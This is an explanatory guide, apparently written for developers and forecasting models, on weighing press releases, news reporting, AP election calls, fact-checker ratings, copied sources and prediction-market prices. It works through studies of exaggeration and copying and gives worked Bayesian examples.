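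A legal penalty for lying also makes a statement more credible. Publicly traded American companies must report a chief executive's departure to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, within four business days. An executive who wilfully certifies a financial report knowing it is false can go to prison for up to 20 years. As an example with invented figures, suppose a company has a strong motive to report good news (a = 0.9), and the threat of prison raises the chance that it is reliable from 0.5 to 0.95. The likelihood ratio for its good news then rises from about 2 to about 22.

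Filings can still be false, as Enron's were. The penalties also apply mainly to statements of fact. American law gives companies some protection for forecasts that come with a suitable warning, which is why so many releases end with a paragraph about "forward-looking statements". A model should treat the statements it covers as the company's hopes.

Candidates in American elections also generally have to file reports of the donations they receive. If A's campaign boasts of a record month, the model should look for the filing, which will probably also list the larger donors.

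### How exaggeration gets into the news

University press releases are useful for measuring how much an interested party exaggerates, because anyone can compare a release with the study it describes. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compares 462 health-related releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, and 668 related news stories with the original studies.

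They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article by giving readers more direct advice, turning a correlation into a cause (for example, changing "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" to "drinking wine increases cancer risk"), or applying a result from mice to people. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the analysis with releases from 2014 and 2015.

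| Type of exaggeration | Releases that had it | News stories that had it when the release did | News stories that had it when the release didn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice, 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice, 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Correlation as cause, 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Correlation as cause, 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals to people, 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Animals to people, 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

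The link between exaggeration in press releases and exaggeration in news held up for causal claims and for animal research, but not for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice explains the missing link. Under that definition, a journalist who reports a benefit of chocolate and sensibly adds that readers shouldn't overindulge would count as exaggerating.

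For causal claims, the 2011 figures imply that roughly 70% of the exaggerated news stories came from releases that were already exaggerated. A model that checked such a story against the release would find that the two agreed. It would have to read the journal article to find the exaggeration, and that is a partial check because journal articles can exaggerate too.

None of this proves that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because journalists may be tempted to overstate the same studies that press officers do. Adams, Challenger and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019). Nine British press offices sent them 312 releases before publication. For a random selection, the researchers suggested headlines and claims that matched the strength of the evidence, or a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect.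 The press offices could reject these suggestions.

News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had set out to correct the release's claims and 52% when they had not. For the main claims in the stories, the figures were 62% and 60%, a difference that could easily be chance. The test was weak because many of the untouched releases were already cautious. When the researchers grouped the releases by what they finally contained, the gap in headlines was much larger, 60% against 32%, but that comparison was not randomised. The results suggest that better releases improve the news somewhat, but the size of the effect is unclear.

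When a press release explained whether its study could establish a cause, about 20% of the resulting news stories did too, compared with practically none when the release had no such explanation. A model should therefore treat the absence of a caveat in a news story as almost no evidence that the research doesn't need one.

Exaggeration also seems to bring universities little extra news coverage. Neither British study of releases found a clear increase, and the cautious releases in the trial attracted as much news as the others. But a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues cite found that exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

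### Copied text under a newspaper's name

Health is an extreme case, but other news also relies heavily on material from outside the newsroom. In *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues examined 2,207 domestic stories from five national newspapers and 402 television and radio news items, all from two weeks in spring 2006. For each one, they searched for a press release or news agency report with the same content. News agencies, or wire services, sell ready-made reports to other outlets.

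Nearly half of the newspaper stories came wholly or mainly from agency copy or other media. About 19% came wholly or mainly from public relations material, and the two groups overlap because agencies also rewrite press releases. Readers could not have guessed this from the bylines, since named journalists had signed 72% of the stories and the papers credited an agency for only 1%. A *Daily Mail* article about a hay fever vaccine, for example, carried a reporter's name but added nothing to the manufacturer's release.

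Lewis and colleagues also found that only half of the newspaper stories made any visible attempt to verify their main source or put it in context. Fewer than one in five did so meaningfully, compared with 42% of broadcast stories. When an online lender publicised research claiming that young people were growing more impatient, newspapers repeated the claim fairly uncritically. BBC radio's *Today* programme interviewed the company's founder alongside a psychologist, who criticised the findings and the practice of commissioning hasty research for publicity.

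In Press Gazette, a British trade publication, news editors disputed the findings. One said that his staff spent time checking and expanding agency reports and any newsworthy releases. The study could have missed some of that work, because a reporter who calls a company to confirm a release may print nothing that shows the call. But a model, too, sees only the checking that appears in print, so a low figure is still a reasonable guide to how much verification it should assume. The study is also 20 years old, so it doesn't show how much copying goes on in 2026.

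Some press releases reach news sites without passing through a newsroom. An organisation pays a distribution service such as PR Newswire or Business Wire, which sends the text to many subscribers. Some news sites publish the feed automatically, with a note that their journalists had no part in it. The Associated Press has carried paid releases on its own website under such a notice.

Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, a study of planted articles, that the indexes behind commercial search services mix paid press-release wires with major publishers, and that anyone can publish through these wires. The model then receives a passage with a respected newspaper's web address, possibly without the notice identifying it as a press release. A system that grades pages by domain would give the company's marketing copy the same grade as the newspaper's own reporting.

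In 2000, a hoax press release moved the share price of Emulex, a Californian technology company. Mark Jakob, aged 23, had recently worked for Internet Wire, which distributed press releases. The SEC (2000) alleged that he had sold short 3,000 Emulex shares at around $80. He would profit only if the price fell, but it rose above $100. Jakob then got his former employer to issue a release in Emulex's name. According to the release, the chief executive had resigned, the SEC was investigating, and the company was cutting its reported earnings.

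On 25 August 2000, several news organisations republished the fake press release. The SEC later found that Emulex's share price fell from $103.94 to $43 in the next 16 minutes, cutting the company's market value by $2.2 billion. Nasdaq halted trading, and the shares resumed trading later that day after the hoax came to light. Jakob pleaded guilty to fraud and was sentenced to 44 months in prison, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001).

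Every statement in the release damaged Emulex, so a model that applied the rule about admissions would have treated it as especially credible. That rule works only if the organisation actually wrote the release. If a release is surprising, a model should look for it on the organisation's website and, for a listed company, in the regulator's database. It should allow for delay, since a genuine resignation may take several days to appear in the database.

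### What a newsroom does before it publishes

Original reporting usually starts with a claim that somebody wants to spread. Suppose an aide to A tells the local newspaper that A's opponent owes the city $30,000 in property tax.

The reporter first looks for the debt in the city's tax records. If it's there, the aide's motives matter much less, because the tax office had no reason to favour either candidate when it recorded the debt. The reporter still has to check the record, since it might belong to another person with the same name. The reporter might also find someone at the tax office who knows the account, but that person corroborates the claim only if they didn't hear about the debt from A's campaign.

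Next the reporter puts the allegation to the opponent and allows time for a reply. This is partly for fairness, but it is also one of the best ways to test the claim, because the opponent has the strongest motive to disprove it and probably the best evidence. If a receipt exists, he will produce it, and the reporter will change or drop the story. If he calls the story a smear without disputing the debt, it becomes slightly more likely that he owes the money.

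An editor who did none of the reporting then asks how the reporter knows each fact. A lawyer may ask too, since a false accusation can lead to an expensive libel case. If an error still gets through, a careful newspaper corrects the article and states what it changed. A page with a correction can therefore be a better source than one without, but a model needs to make sure it has the corrected version.

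These steps make verified reporting easier to check than a market price. Vincent observes in *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes* that both reporters and markets bring privately held information into the open. But a price can include what an insider knows without revealing what it is, whereas a news story usually states the fact and who supplied it, so another reporter or a model can check it.

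### How the Associated Press calls an election

Few newsrooms publish their checking procedures in as much detail as the Associated Press (AP) does for election results. The United States has no national body that collects results on election night, so AP does it. *How and why the AP declares winners on election night* (Sweedler, 2025) describes how AP's reporters get vote totals directly from local officials, by phone or electronically, while AP also gathers figures from county and state websites. In a general election, AP may make 21,000 updates an hour.

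AP's analysts then ask whether the candidate who is behind can still catch up. A simplified version of the arithmetic for two candidates shows what they need to know. If A leads by L votes and U ballots remain uncounted, the opponent can draw level only by winning this share of them:

share needed = 1/2 + L/(2U)

If candidate A leads by 6,000 votes with 100,000 ballots left to count, the opponent needs 53% of them to catch up. If most of those are postal ballots, and the opponent has won 54% of the postal ballots so far, he could well overtake A. With only 20,000 ballots left, he would need 65%, which is out of reach unless the remaining ballots are very different from those already counted. A model given only the size of the lead could not tell these two situations apart.

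The number of uncounted ballots is often an estimate, and their type matters because Democrats have been more likely than Republicans to vote by mail since 2020. Sweedler gives two reasons for waiting to call a race. A competitive race is "too early to call" while officials are still counting large numbers of votes. It may be "too close to call" if no winner is clear even after they have counted everything except provisional and late-arriving postal ballots.

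In lopsided races, AP sometimes names a winner as soon as the polls close. OPB's *The AP has called winners in elections for more than 170 years* (2024) explains that AP does so only if VoteCast, its large survey of voters, confirms the expected result. The survey alone would not be accurate enough to call close races. AP-NORC's *AP VoteCast 2024 General Election* reports that VoteCast picked the right winner in 96% of the elections for president, Senate and governor, which is excellent for a survey but would mean about four wrong calls in 100 races if AP relied on it alone.

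According to the Associated Press' *How we declare winners*, AP makes no projections and names no "apparent" or "likely" winners. Other organisations' calls don't affect its own, and its analysts don't debate with campaigns. If a candidate claims victory before AP has called the race, AP reports the claim as news and explains why it has not made a call. A model that reads isolated passages could mistake such a claim for a result, because the sentence "The candidate declared victory on Tuesday night" can appear in a careful AP story about a race AP has not called.

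This caution can delay an answer by days. AP called the 2020 presidential election four days after election day. *More than a dozen key races remain too early to call* (PBS News, 2026) reports that more than a dozen races were still uncalled a week after the midterms of 3 November 2026. If a user asks who won during such a wait, the model should give the current count and say the race is "not yet called", even if a betting market has one candidate at 97 cents.

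Other outlets sometimes change the meaning of an AP call when they repeat it. News From The States' *Democrats win sizable US House majority amid sweep of close races* (2026) describes AP as the site's source for the "projected winner" of congressional races, although AP doesn't make projections. Boston's public radio station WBUR (2024) says it is one of thousands of outlets that rely on AP's calls, and *How NPR makes race calls in the 2026 election* (Pratz, 2026) explains that NPR relies on them too. A model that finds the same winner on all these sites has probably found a single judgement by AP. A call also has no legal force, because election officials certify the result later, typically after several weeks.

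### How far fact-checkers and rating services agree

Unlike election calls, most published claims have no official result to compare them with, so researchers have instead measured whether people who check the same claim reach the same verdict.

Chloe Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018) compared two American fact-checkers, PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. The two fact-checkers agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in between, such as those rated "half true" or "mostly false". Sian Lee and colleagues (2023) found far more agreement between PolitiFact and another fact-checker, Snopes. After they adjusted for small differences between the rating scales, only one of 749 matching claims had conflicting verdicts.

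Two facts help reconcile these results. Lee and colleagues' adjustment removed many of the one-step disagreements that Lim counted. Two fact-checkers are also most likely to examine the same claim when it is a widely shared falsehood, which is easier to judge. A model can rely heavily on a verdict of "false" from an established fact-checker. If the verdict is "half true", the model should read the article to find out which part of the claim is true, since another fact-checker might well have chosen a different label for the same evidence.

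Rating services grade whole outlets. NewsGuard, one of the best known, scores news sites out of 100 on nine criteria, including whether they publish false content, correct their errors and keep news separate from opinion. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* notes that NewsGuard treats sites scoring below 60 as unreliable. With little change, such a score could serve as the Admiralty letter, which grades a source's reliability.

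*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings that together covered 11,520 web domains. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. After the researchers filled in missing ratings statistically, a single underlying quality score accounted for 68% of the variation.

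The sets of ratings agreed more on rankings than on absolute scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the *Chicago Tribune* got 0.92 from NewsGuard and 0.58 from a panel of professional fact-checkers. A developer who excluded everything below 0.60 would therefore keep the newspaper using NewsGuard's ratings but drop it using the panel's. The progressive site Common Dreams got 0.75 from one service and 0.03 from the panel. A developer who uses ratings would do better to average several sets than to apply one cut-off.

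Agreement among raters also doesn't prove that they are right. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a bias common to all six sets would carry over into the combined score. Each domain also gets a single rating for everything it publishes, although the *New York Times* runs opinion columns and many low-rated sites reprint accurate AP stories.

### Where checked news still goes wrong

Errors are most common in the first hours after an event, when reporters have had little time to check. In January 2011, after a gunman shot Congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords in Arizona, NPR wrongly reported that she had died, based on two government sources. CNN, Fox News, the *New York Times* and other outlets repeated the report. In 2012 CNN and Fox News had the text of a Supreme Court ruling but still announced that the court had struck down the requirement to buy health insurance. The court had upheld the requirement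 as a tax, which became clear later in the ruling.

When a court rules on the runoff's postal ballots, a model should prefer an article from that evening to one published five minutes after the ruling, even if the earlier one comes from a slightly better newspaper. If only early reports exist, the answer should make that clear.

The Giffords case also shows how errors spread between newsrooms with high standards. The outlets that reported Median Strategies' invented Los Angeles poll made a similar mistake. Agency copy increases the risk, because many newspapers treat it as already checked.

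Anonymous sources make a story harder to judge. They are sometimes the only people who can reveal wrongdoing, and a good newsroom's editors may know who they are. Readers don't, so they can't answer the historians' questions about motive and opportunity. Julia Hobsbawm, a public relations executive, told Lewis and colleagues that the phrase "sources close to" had become an excuse for relying on one person. A model should look for any details the article gives about the source's position. "Two city officials who have read the audit" could at least have known the truth, but "a source close to the campaign" may be someone who works for it.

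Newsrooms also choose what to cover, partly based on who has the resources to attract their attention. In Lewis and colleagues' newspaper sample, businesses supplied 38% of the public relations material that reached print, while charities and pressure groups supplied 11%. Even if each story is accurate, the coverage as a whole can favour companies that can afford a press office. Counting articles for and against a claim is therefore a poor way to judge it.

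A lack of coverage can be informative too, but only for events that reporters would certainly have noticed. If A had withdrawn from the runoff yesterday, every local outlet would have reported it by now, so the lack of reports is strong evidence that A is still running. A lack of reports on whether volunteers knocked on 40,000 doors is almost no evidence either way, because probably nobody checked.

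Prediction markets have put new pressure on journalists. Vincent notes that bettors with money on an event have pushed journalists to confirm or deny it, and that reporters may be tempted to bet on stories they haven't yet published. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, has barred its journalists from these markets. There is little sign so far that bettors have changed much of what newspapers print. The risk is greatest when a contract pays out according to a single news report.

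### How to tell a release from a report

A model can usually work out what kind of text it has, provided it opens the whole page.

| Where to look | Press release | Rewritten release | Original reporting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top of the page | A release wire's name, or "for immediate release" | A reporter's name, or just "staff" | A reporter's name, often with a location |
| Quotations | Only the organisation and its partners, in polished sentences | The same quotations, often after "said in a statement" | People with no tie to the organisation, including critics |
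| Evidence | The organisation's own figures | The same figures, often in the same order | Records and interviews that the reporter identifies |
| The other side | Absent | Absent, or one added line | A reply, or a note that someone declined to comment |
| End of the page | A press contact and an "About" paragraph | Often nothing | Sometimes a correction or a note on methods |

These are tendencies, and several can mislead. For example, a short original story may quote only one person. A forger can imitate every item in the last column, so the marks are more useful for spotting text that has lost its label than for detecting deliberate fakes.

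The most reliable way to check whether an article relies on a press release is to search for one of its distinctive quotations, in quotation marks. If the same sentence appears in a release, the model can compare the two texts to find what the newsroom added. Suppose an article headlined "A surges ahead in runoff" repeats the campaign's claim of an eight-point lead and a quotation from its manager, and adds only when the polls open. The model should give the claim of a lead the same weight as the campaign's own release. If the article also reports that the pollster interviewed 300 people, all of them registered with A's party, the newspaper has checked the claim, and that detail is more useful than the rest of the article.

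## Combining evidence when sources copy one another

Suppose a search about the runoff returns five pages that all say candidate A leads by eight points: a regional newspaper, a radio station's site, two local blogs and a page that collects polls. If each page reported its own poll, with a likelihood ratio of 3, a model could multiply the ratios:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

From even odds, that would put A's chance of winning above 99%. But suppose all five pages took the figure from one memo sent by A's campaign. The model then has only the campaign's claim, with the ratio of 1.125 from the earlier example, and A's chance is 53%.

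### Why copies add nothing

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the reports are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false, meaning that in either case one source's report doesn't make another's more likely. Agreement alone doesn't show that sources are dependent. Two reporters at the same rally will agree on where it took place because they were both there.

Shared mistakes are good evidence of copying. Langlois and Seignobos explain that copyists working separately are unlikely to make the same mistakes in the same places, so manuscripts with the same errors must have a common ancestor. If three news sites give the same wrong date for a poll, they probably got it from one another or from the same press release.

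The philosopher Alvin Goldman applied this idea to people in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He asked whether a layperson should side with the larger group when experts disagree. In Bayesian terms, the answer depends on what each extra expert adds:

ratio added by a second source = P(it agrees, if the first is right) / P(it agrees, if the first is wrong)

A guru's devoted follower agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong. The probability of agreement is 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a thousand such followers would not change the odds that the guru is right. The followers' qualifications make no difference if they would have repeated a mistake just as readily.

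Jennifer Lackey replied in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that experts rarely rely on each other so blindly. Someone who has checked a colleague's reliability and watches for signs of error is using judgement even when she accepts the colleague's word, so her agreement should add some evidence.

That is a good objection to ignoring everyone who relies on someone else, but Goldman's ratio can account for it. Suppose a newspaper's reporters check a campaign's claims, and it prints 60% of the true ones and only 20% of the false ones. The ratio is then 3, which means that an article repeating a claim triples the odds that the claim is true. A website that automatically publishes every press release has a ratio of 1, so its repetition leaves the odds unchanged. Since few of the newspaper stories that Lewis and colleagues examined had been meaningfully checked, a model should assume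 a ratio close to 1 unless the article shows signs of checking.

Software can remove the most obvious copies. In their forecasting test, Tao and colleagues merged near-duplicate articles before any model read them, so that repeated coverage would not count as extra evidence. This helps because repetition can sway language models. However, such a filter may miss a rewritten press release if it differs too much from the original.

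### Between copies and independent reports

Most sources fall between these extremes. Two pollsters may interview different people but use the same voter list, and two reporters may write separate stories from the same official's briefing.

Statisticians describe this partial dependence with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. Suppose n reports estimate the same quantity, their errors have the same variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation. The variance of their average is:

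σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

With independent reports it would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reports that would be equally informative:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Five reports with a correlation of 0.8 count as about 1.2 independent reports (5 ÷ 4.2). The table shows how five reports change even odds if each has a ratio of 3 on its own.

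| Correlation | Effective number | Combined ratio | Resulting probability | Most that any number of reports could be worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 243 | 99.6% | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 21 | 95% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 86% | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 79% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 75% | 1 |

The combined ratio is 3 raised to the power of the effective number. This is exact if the errors follow a normal distribution and all five reports give the same figure. Otherwise, it is a rough guide.

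The last column is 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.8, even a thousand reports would be worth only 1.25 independent ones, so a model gains almost nothing from finding more such pages after the first few. The ten polls in the earlier example had 4 points of shared error out of a total of 6. Their correlation was therefore 4²/6², or 0.44, which made the ten worth two independent polls.

A model can't look up the correlation between five web pages, and real sources tend to come in groups. For example, three newspapers may have used the same agency report, while a fourth source is the text of a court ruling. A model would do better to group the pages by origin, give each group one ratio, and multiply the ratios. It can use the formula as a rough correction when separate groups share something, such as the same voter list.

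### When several AI forecasters agree

Agreement among three chatbots can be weak corroboration, because they can make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 settled questions from Metaculus. The models could not search, and some probably knew outcomes from their training data. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers they had most likely seen.

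The three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters under the formula. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people in a crowd. Three people with correlations in that range would be equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5 independent forecasters.

The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how far the models share mistakes, because Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is always 0 or 1. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecast has a large error in the same direction. If two forecasters guessed the chance of heads in coin tosses, and their guesses varied independently around 50% with a standard deviation of about 20 points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86 because both are measured against the same tosses. A clearer sign of shared mistakes is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7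 to 14 points on average.

Combining newer models that can read web pages doesn't seem to help much either. In the test by Tao and colleagues, averaging four models gave a Brier score of 0.219, slightly worse than the best single model's 0.217. All four had read the same pages, so they were all missing the same facts.

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tried weighting models instead of averaging them equally. Fifteen models answered 94 Manifold questions that settled after the models' training data ended. The simple average scored 0.313, while a logistic regression with weights learned from 160 older questions scored 0.241. Models whose errors differed from the rest tended to get larger weights, and the weights had almost no relation to accuracy. Nine models had negative weights, so a high forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

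Douven concludes that the benefit comes from combining models that make different errors. The evidence for this is weaker than the drop from 0.313 suggests, because forecasting 50% on every question would have scored 0.25. The weighted forecast also beat the average on only 46 of the 94 questions. A simpler formula using two of the models scored 0.243, but it can only produce forecasts between 27% and 73%, so part of its gain probably comes from avoiding confident mistakes.

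Running one model several times and averaging its forecasts helps a little. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. On one set of questions, a single run scored 0.1182 and the average of ten runs scored 0.1140, where lower is better. When a language model chose the best of the ten forecasts, the score was 0.1191, slightly worse than a single run.

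Results were better when a supervising model identified the facts on which the runs disagreed and searched for them, which brought the score down to 0.1125. If three chatbots disagree about the runoff because one thinks the court has excluded some postal ballots, reading the ruling will help more than asking a fourth chatbot.

### How bets, polls and news feed one another

Pages of different kinds can also have a single origin. Suppose a poll at noon shows A ahead, and by one o'clock traders have pushed A's price from 62 to 66 cents. A television network then reports that the markets favour A, and the campaign's evening press release cites the poll, the price and the broadcast. A model that gave each page its own ratio would count one poll four times.

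Prediction markets have encouraged part of this loop by partnering with newsrooms. Columbia Journalism Review quotes Polymarket as saying that "journalism is better when it's backed by live markets." A price can add useful context to a story, but it doesn't corroborate the story if traders moved the price after reading the same news.

News reports sometimes cover the bets themselves. After the 2026 midterms, the *New York Times* raised questions about a Polymarket trader's winning bets on Senate races. Abrams (2026) looked at the trader's wider history in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory in NYT's 'suspicious' election betting* and found that it suggested explanations other than insider trading. If a model reads about a suspicious bet while the contract is still open, the price already reflects that bet, so the article is no reason to raise the probability again.

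Bets can also influence reporting. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a war correspondent at the *Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside a Jerusalem suburb without hurting anyone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that days later he received a WhatsApp message that began "You have 90 minutes left to update the lie". It says the *Washington Post* reviewed the message.

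The sender was concerned about a Polymarket contract on the date of an Iranian strike on Israel. Many people had bet on "no" for 10 March, and the strike would not have counted if Israel had intercepted the missile. The Nation (2026) reports that one bettor with $900,000 at stake threatened Fabian's life and claimed to know where his family was. Others shared a doctored screenshot in which he appeared to retract the story. Fox News quotes Fabian as saying that people had bet more than $14 million on the event. He had also received emails asking about the missile, and later understood them as attempts to settle the bet.

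A model that found only the screenshot might have concluded that the newspaper had corrected its report. It could have avoided the mistake by opening the article on the newspaper's own site. Even a genuine correction would deserve a closer look in these circumstances, because people usually trust corrections on the assumption that nobody is forcing the newspaper to make them.

The Washington Examiner's *Prediction markets are fake news machines* describes another case, in which Polymarket settled bets on the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad using war maps from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. In November 2025 a map briefly showed a Russian advance there that had not happened, and the institute later said the edit was unauthorised. The timing would have suited some bettors, but it doesn't prove that anyone changed the map to win a bet.

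Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* relates such incidents to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. A model can read a contract's rules to find which source settles it, then check that source against others that don't affect the payout, such as a military statement or another newspaper's photographs.

Chatbots could also create a feedback loop if forecasters copied their answers. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved slightly towards language models' forecasts, but no more than one would expect if the crowd were simply becoming more accurate. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and Metaculus users are unusually skilled, so it is weak evidence about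 casual bettors.

### Adding a news report to a price

Suppose a contract on A winning the runoff trades at 70 cents. A newspaper that has checked the court file then reports that a judge has ordered officials to count several thousand postal ballots from districts where A is popular. The report has a likelihood ratio of 3.

If the price dates from before the report, and traders had no idea that the order was coming, the model can update it in the usual way:

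odds before = 0.70 ÷ 0.30 = 2.33

odds after = 2.33 × 3 = 7, or 87.5%

If traders have already taken the report into account, the answer is the current price. Suppose the price has risen to 87.5 cents since the report came out. Multiplying the odds by 3 again would count the same ballots twice, giving odds of 21 to 1, or a probability of 95%.

A model can tell these cases apart by comparing the price just before the news first appeared with the price now. The change shows how much weight traders gave the news:

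ratio implied by the price = odds after the news ÷ odds before it

If the price rose from 70 to 80 cents, the odds rose from 2.33 to 4, which implies a ratio of about 1.7. The model had estimated a ratio of 3 for the report. Traders may be slow to react, may have known part of the story already, or may have a better idea of how many ballots are at stake. In a busy market several hours later, slowness is the least likely explanation, so the model should stay close to 80%. If nobody has traded since the report, the price doesn't reflect it, and the 87.5% implied by a ratio of 3 is the better estimate.

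Traders can also take news into account before it happens. Suppose they had put the chance of this court order at 90%, and thought A would have only a 40% chance of winning without it. For the price to have been 70 cents, A's chance with the order must be:

(0.70 − 0.10 × 0.40) ÷ 0.90 = 73%

The order therefore moves the estimate by only three points, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.2. The ratio of 3 would be right for someone who knew nothing about the case, but not for traders who had followed it for weeks. A model should look for earlier coverage before deciding how surprising an event was.

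When there is no news, the best forecast of tomorrow's price is normally today's price. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, trained on more than 3,000 Polymarket and Kalshi markets, that leaves the expected price unchanged on days when no event explains a movement. A browsing model could use the same default.

Real markets can react to news quickly or slowly. On 27 June 2025 Elon Musk announced that xAI would release Grok 4 just after 4 July. Alur and colleagues report that the price of a contract on whether it would be released by the end of the year jumped to between 95 and 99 cents. Because the new price reflected the announcement, the two together were only one piece of evidence.

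Tao and colleagues describe a market that reacted more slowly than the models. It was on whether a Metascore, an average of critics' reviews, would exceed 90. Scores above 90 appeared online the day after release, and the models' forecasts rose sharply while the market stayed below 50%. The models were right. But before a September decision by Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, all four models kept lowering their forecasts of a rate rise because their notes stressed softer inflation. The market price went up, and the bank raised rates. The published Metascore had almost settled the first question, but traders could judge the importance of softer inflation as well as the models could.

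### What models have added to market prices

Twenty-two economists argued in *Science* in 2008 that market prices could make poll-based forecasts more accurate, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Markets Get a Lot Wrong, and One Thing Right* (2026). Researchers have now started to test whether a language model that reads the news can improve on a market price.

Alur and colleagues report some of the most encouraging results. Their system had a Brier score of 0.108 on a standard set of 498 forecasting questions. A panel of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts, scored 0.111, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

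The system was compared with markets by finding which weighted average of its forecast and the market price would have given the best Brier score, with weights that had to add up to 1. On 76 questions from prediction markets, the system's forecast got a weight of 0.87 and the price 0.14 (both rounded). On a larger set with stricter requirements for trading, the forecast got 0.33 and the price 0.67.

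Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower type of bet in *Forecasting Future Language*, on whether a company's executives would say a particular word in their next call with investors. They gave GPT-5.1 the transcript of the previous call and up to 100 news items published more than a week before the next one. GPT-5.1 scored 0.199 without the market price and 0.167 when the price simply appeared in the prompt, where lower is better. The price alone scored 0.140, so GPT-5.1 would have scored better by repeating it.

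They then told GPT-5.1 to start from the price and revise it based on the text, a method they call market-conditioned prompting. This improved the score to 0.147, still worse than the price alone. A mixture of 70% price and 30% revised forecast scored 0.139.

The next table puts these results beside the blends that Tao and colleagues tested with the average of their four models.

| Questions | Model | Market | Blend | Market's weight in the blend |
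| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 76 from the standard set | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 14% |
| 1,610 with a minimum of trading | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 67% |
| 856 on words in company calls | 0.147 | 0.140 | 0.139 | 70% |
| 144 from September 2026 | 0.219 | 0.176 | 0.179 | 80% |

In the September 2026 test, an equal blend scored 0.189, so each reduction in the models' weight helped, and the market alone did best.

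A little algebra helps explain why the results differ. Let M be the model's Brier score, P the market price's score, and C the average product of their errors on the same question. If the model gets a weight of w, the blend scores:

w²M + (1 − w)²P + 2w(1 − w)C

Giving the model a small weight improves on the market only if C is lower than P, so a less accurate forecaster can still help if its errors are different enough from the market's. The published scores imply that C was about 0.096 for the 1,610 questions, well below the market's 0.111. For the words in company calls it was 0.136, just below 0.140. For the September questions it was 0.180, above the market's 0.176, so on average including those models would not have improved on the market.

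### Why the results differ

Trading activity is one likely reason. The standard set drew questions from several forecasting sites, including the play-money site Manifold, and some of its questions will not settle for decades, so traders have little reason to correct the prices. For the larger set, Alur and colleagues excluded markets that had been open for less than a week or had traded fewer than 5,000 contracts. That minimum is still low, since 5,000 contracts that pay $1 each cost less than $5,000.

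The weight of 0.87 also needs correcting for copying. The system's score of 0.075 on the 76 questions appears to come from a version that was given the market price, because without the price it scored 0.085. The regression may therefore have given the price little weight partly because the forecast already included it. With so few questions, the system's true weight could be anywhere from 0.42 to 1.

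In the same experiment, the model scored 0.116 with neither the price nor a search. Showing it the price improved its score to 0.103, a gain about 42% as large as the one from searching. The price is thus a partial substitute for reading the news, so a model that has read both has less evidence than it seems to have.

Trading activity can't fully explain the different results. Tao and colleagues included quiet, moderate and busy markets, and the blends failed to beat the price. Their questions came mostly from sport and culture, closed within two weeks, and started with prices between 10% and 90%. Alur and colleagues left out sport and chose politics, economics and technology, where careful reading may reveal more. Their models could also follow up each search result with new searches, while the models in the September test read stored pages. In Alur and colleagues' tests, adaptive searching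 beat a fixed list of queries with both search services.

These choices also make scores hard to compare across rows of the table. Excluding prices below 10% and above 90% removes the easiest questions, so a market score of 0.176 on one set doesn't mean its traders were worse than those who scored 0.097 on another.

Some of the gains may be due to luck. The 1,610 questions came from only 322 markets, each sampled at five dates, so one surprising outcome counted five times. In a live test on 64 markets, the system, which saw no market prices, scored 0.100 against the market's 0.111, but the sample was too small to show which was more accurate.

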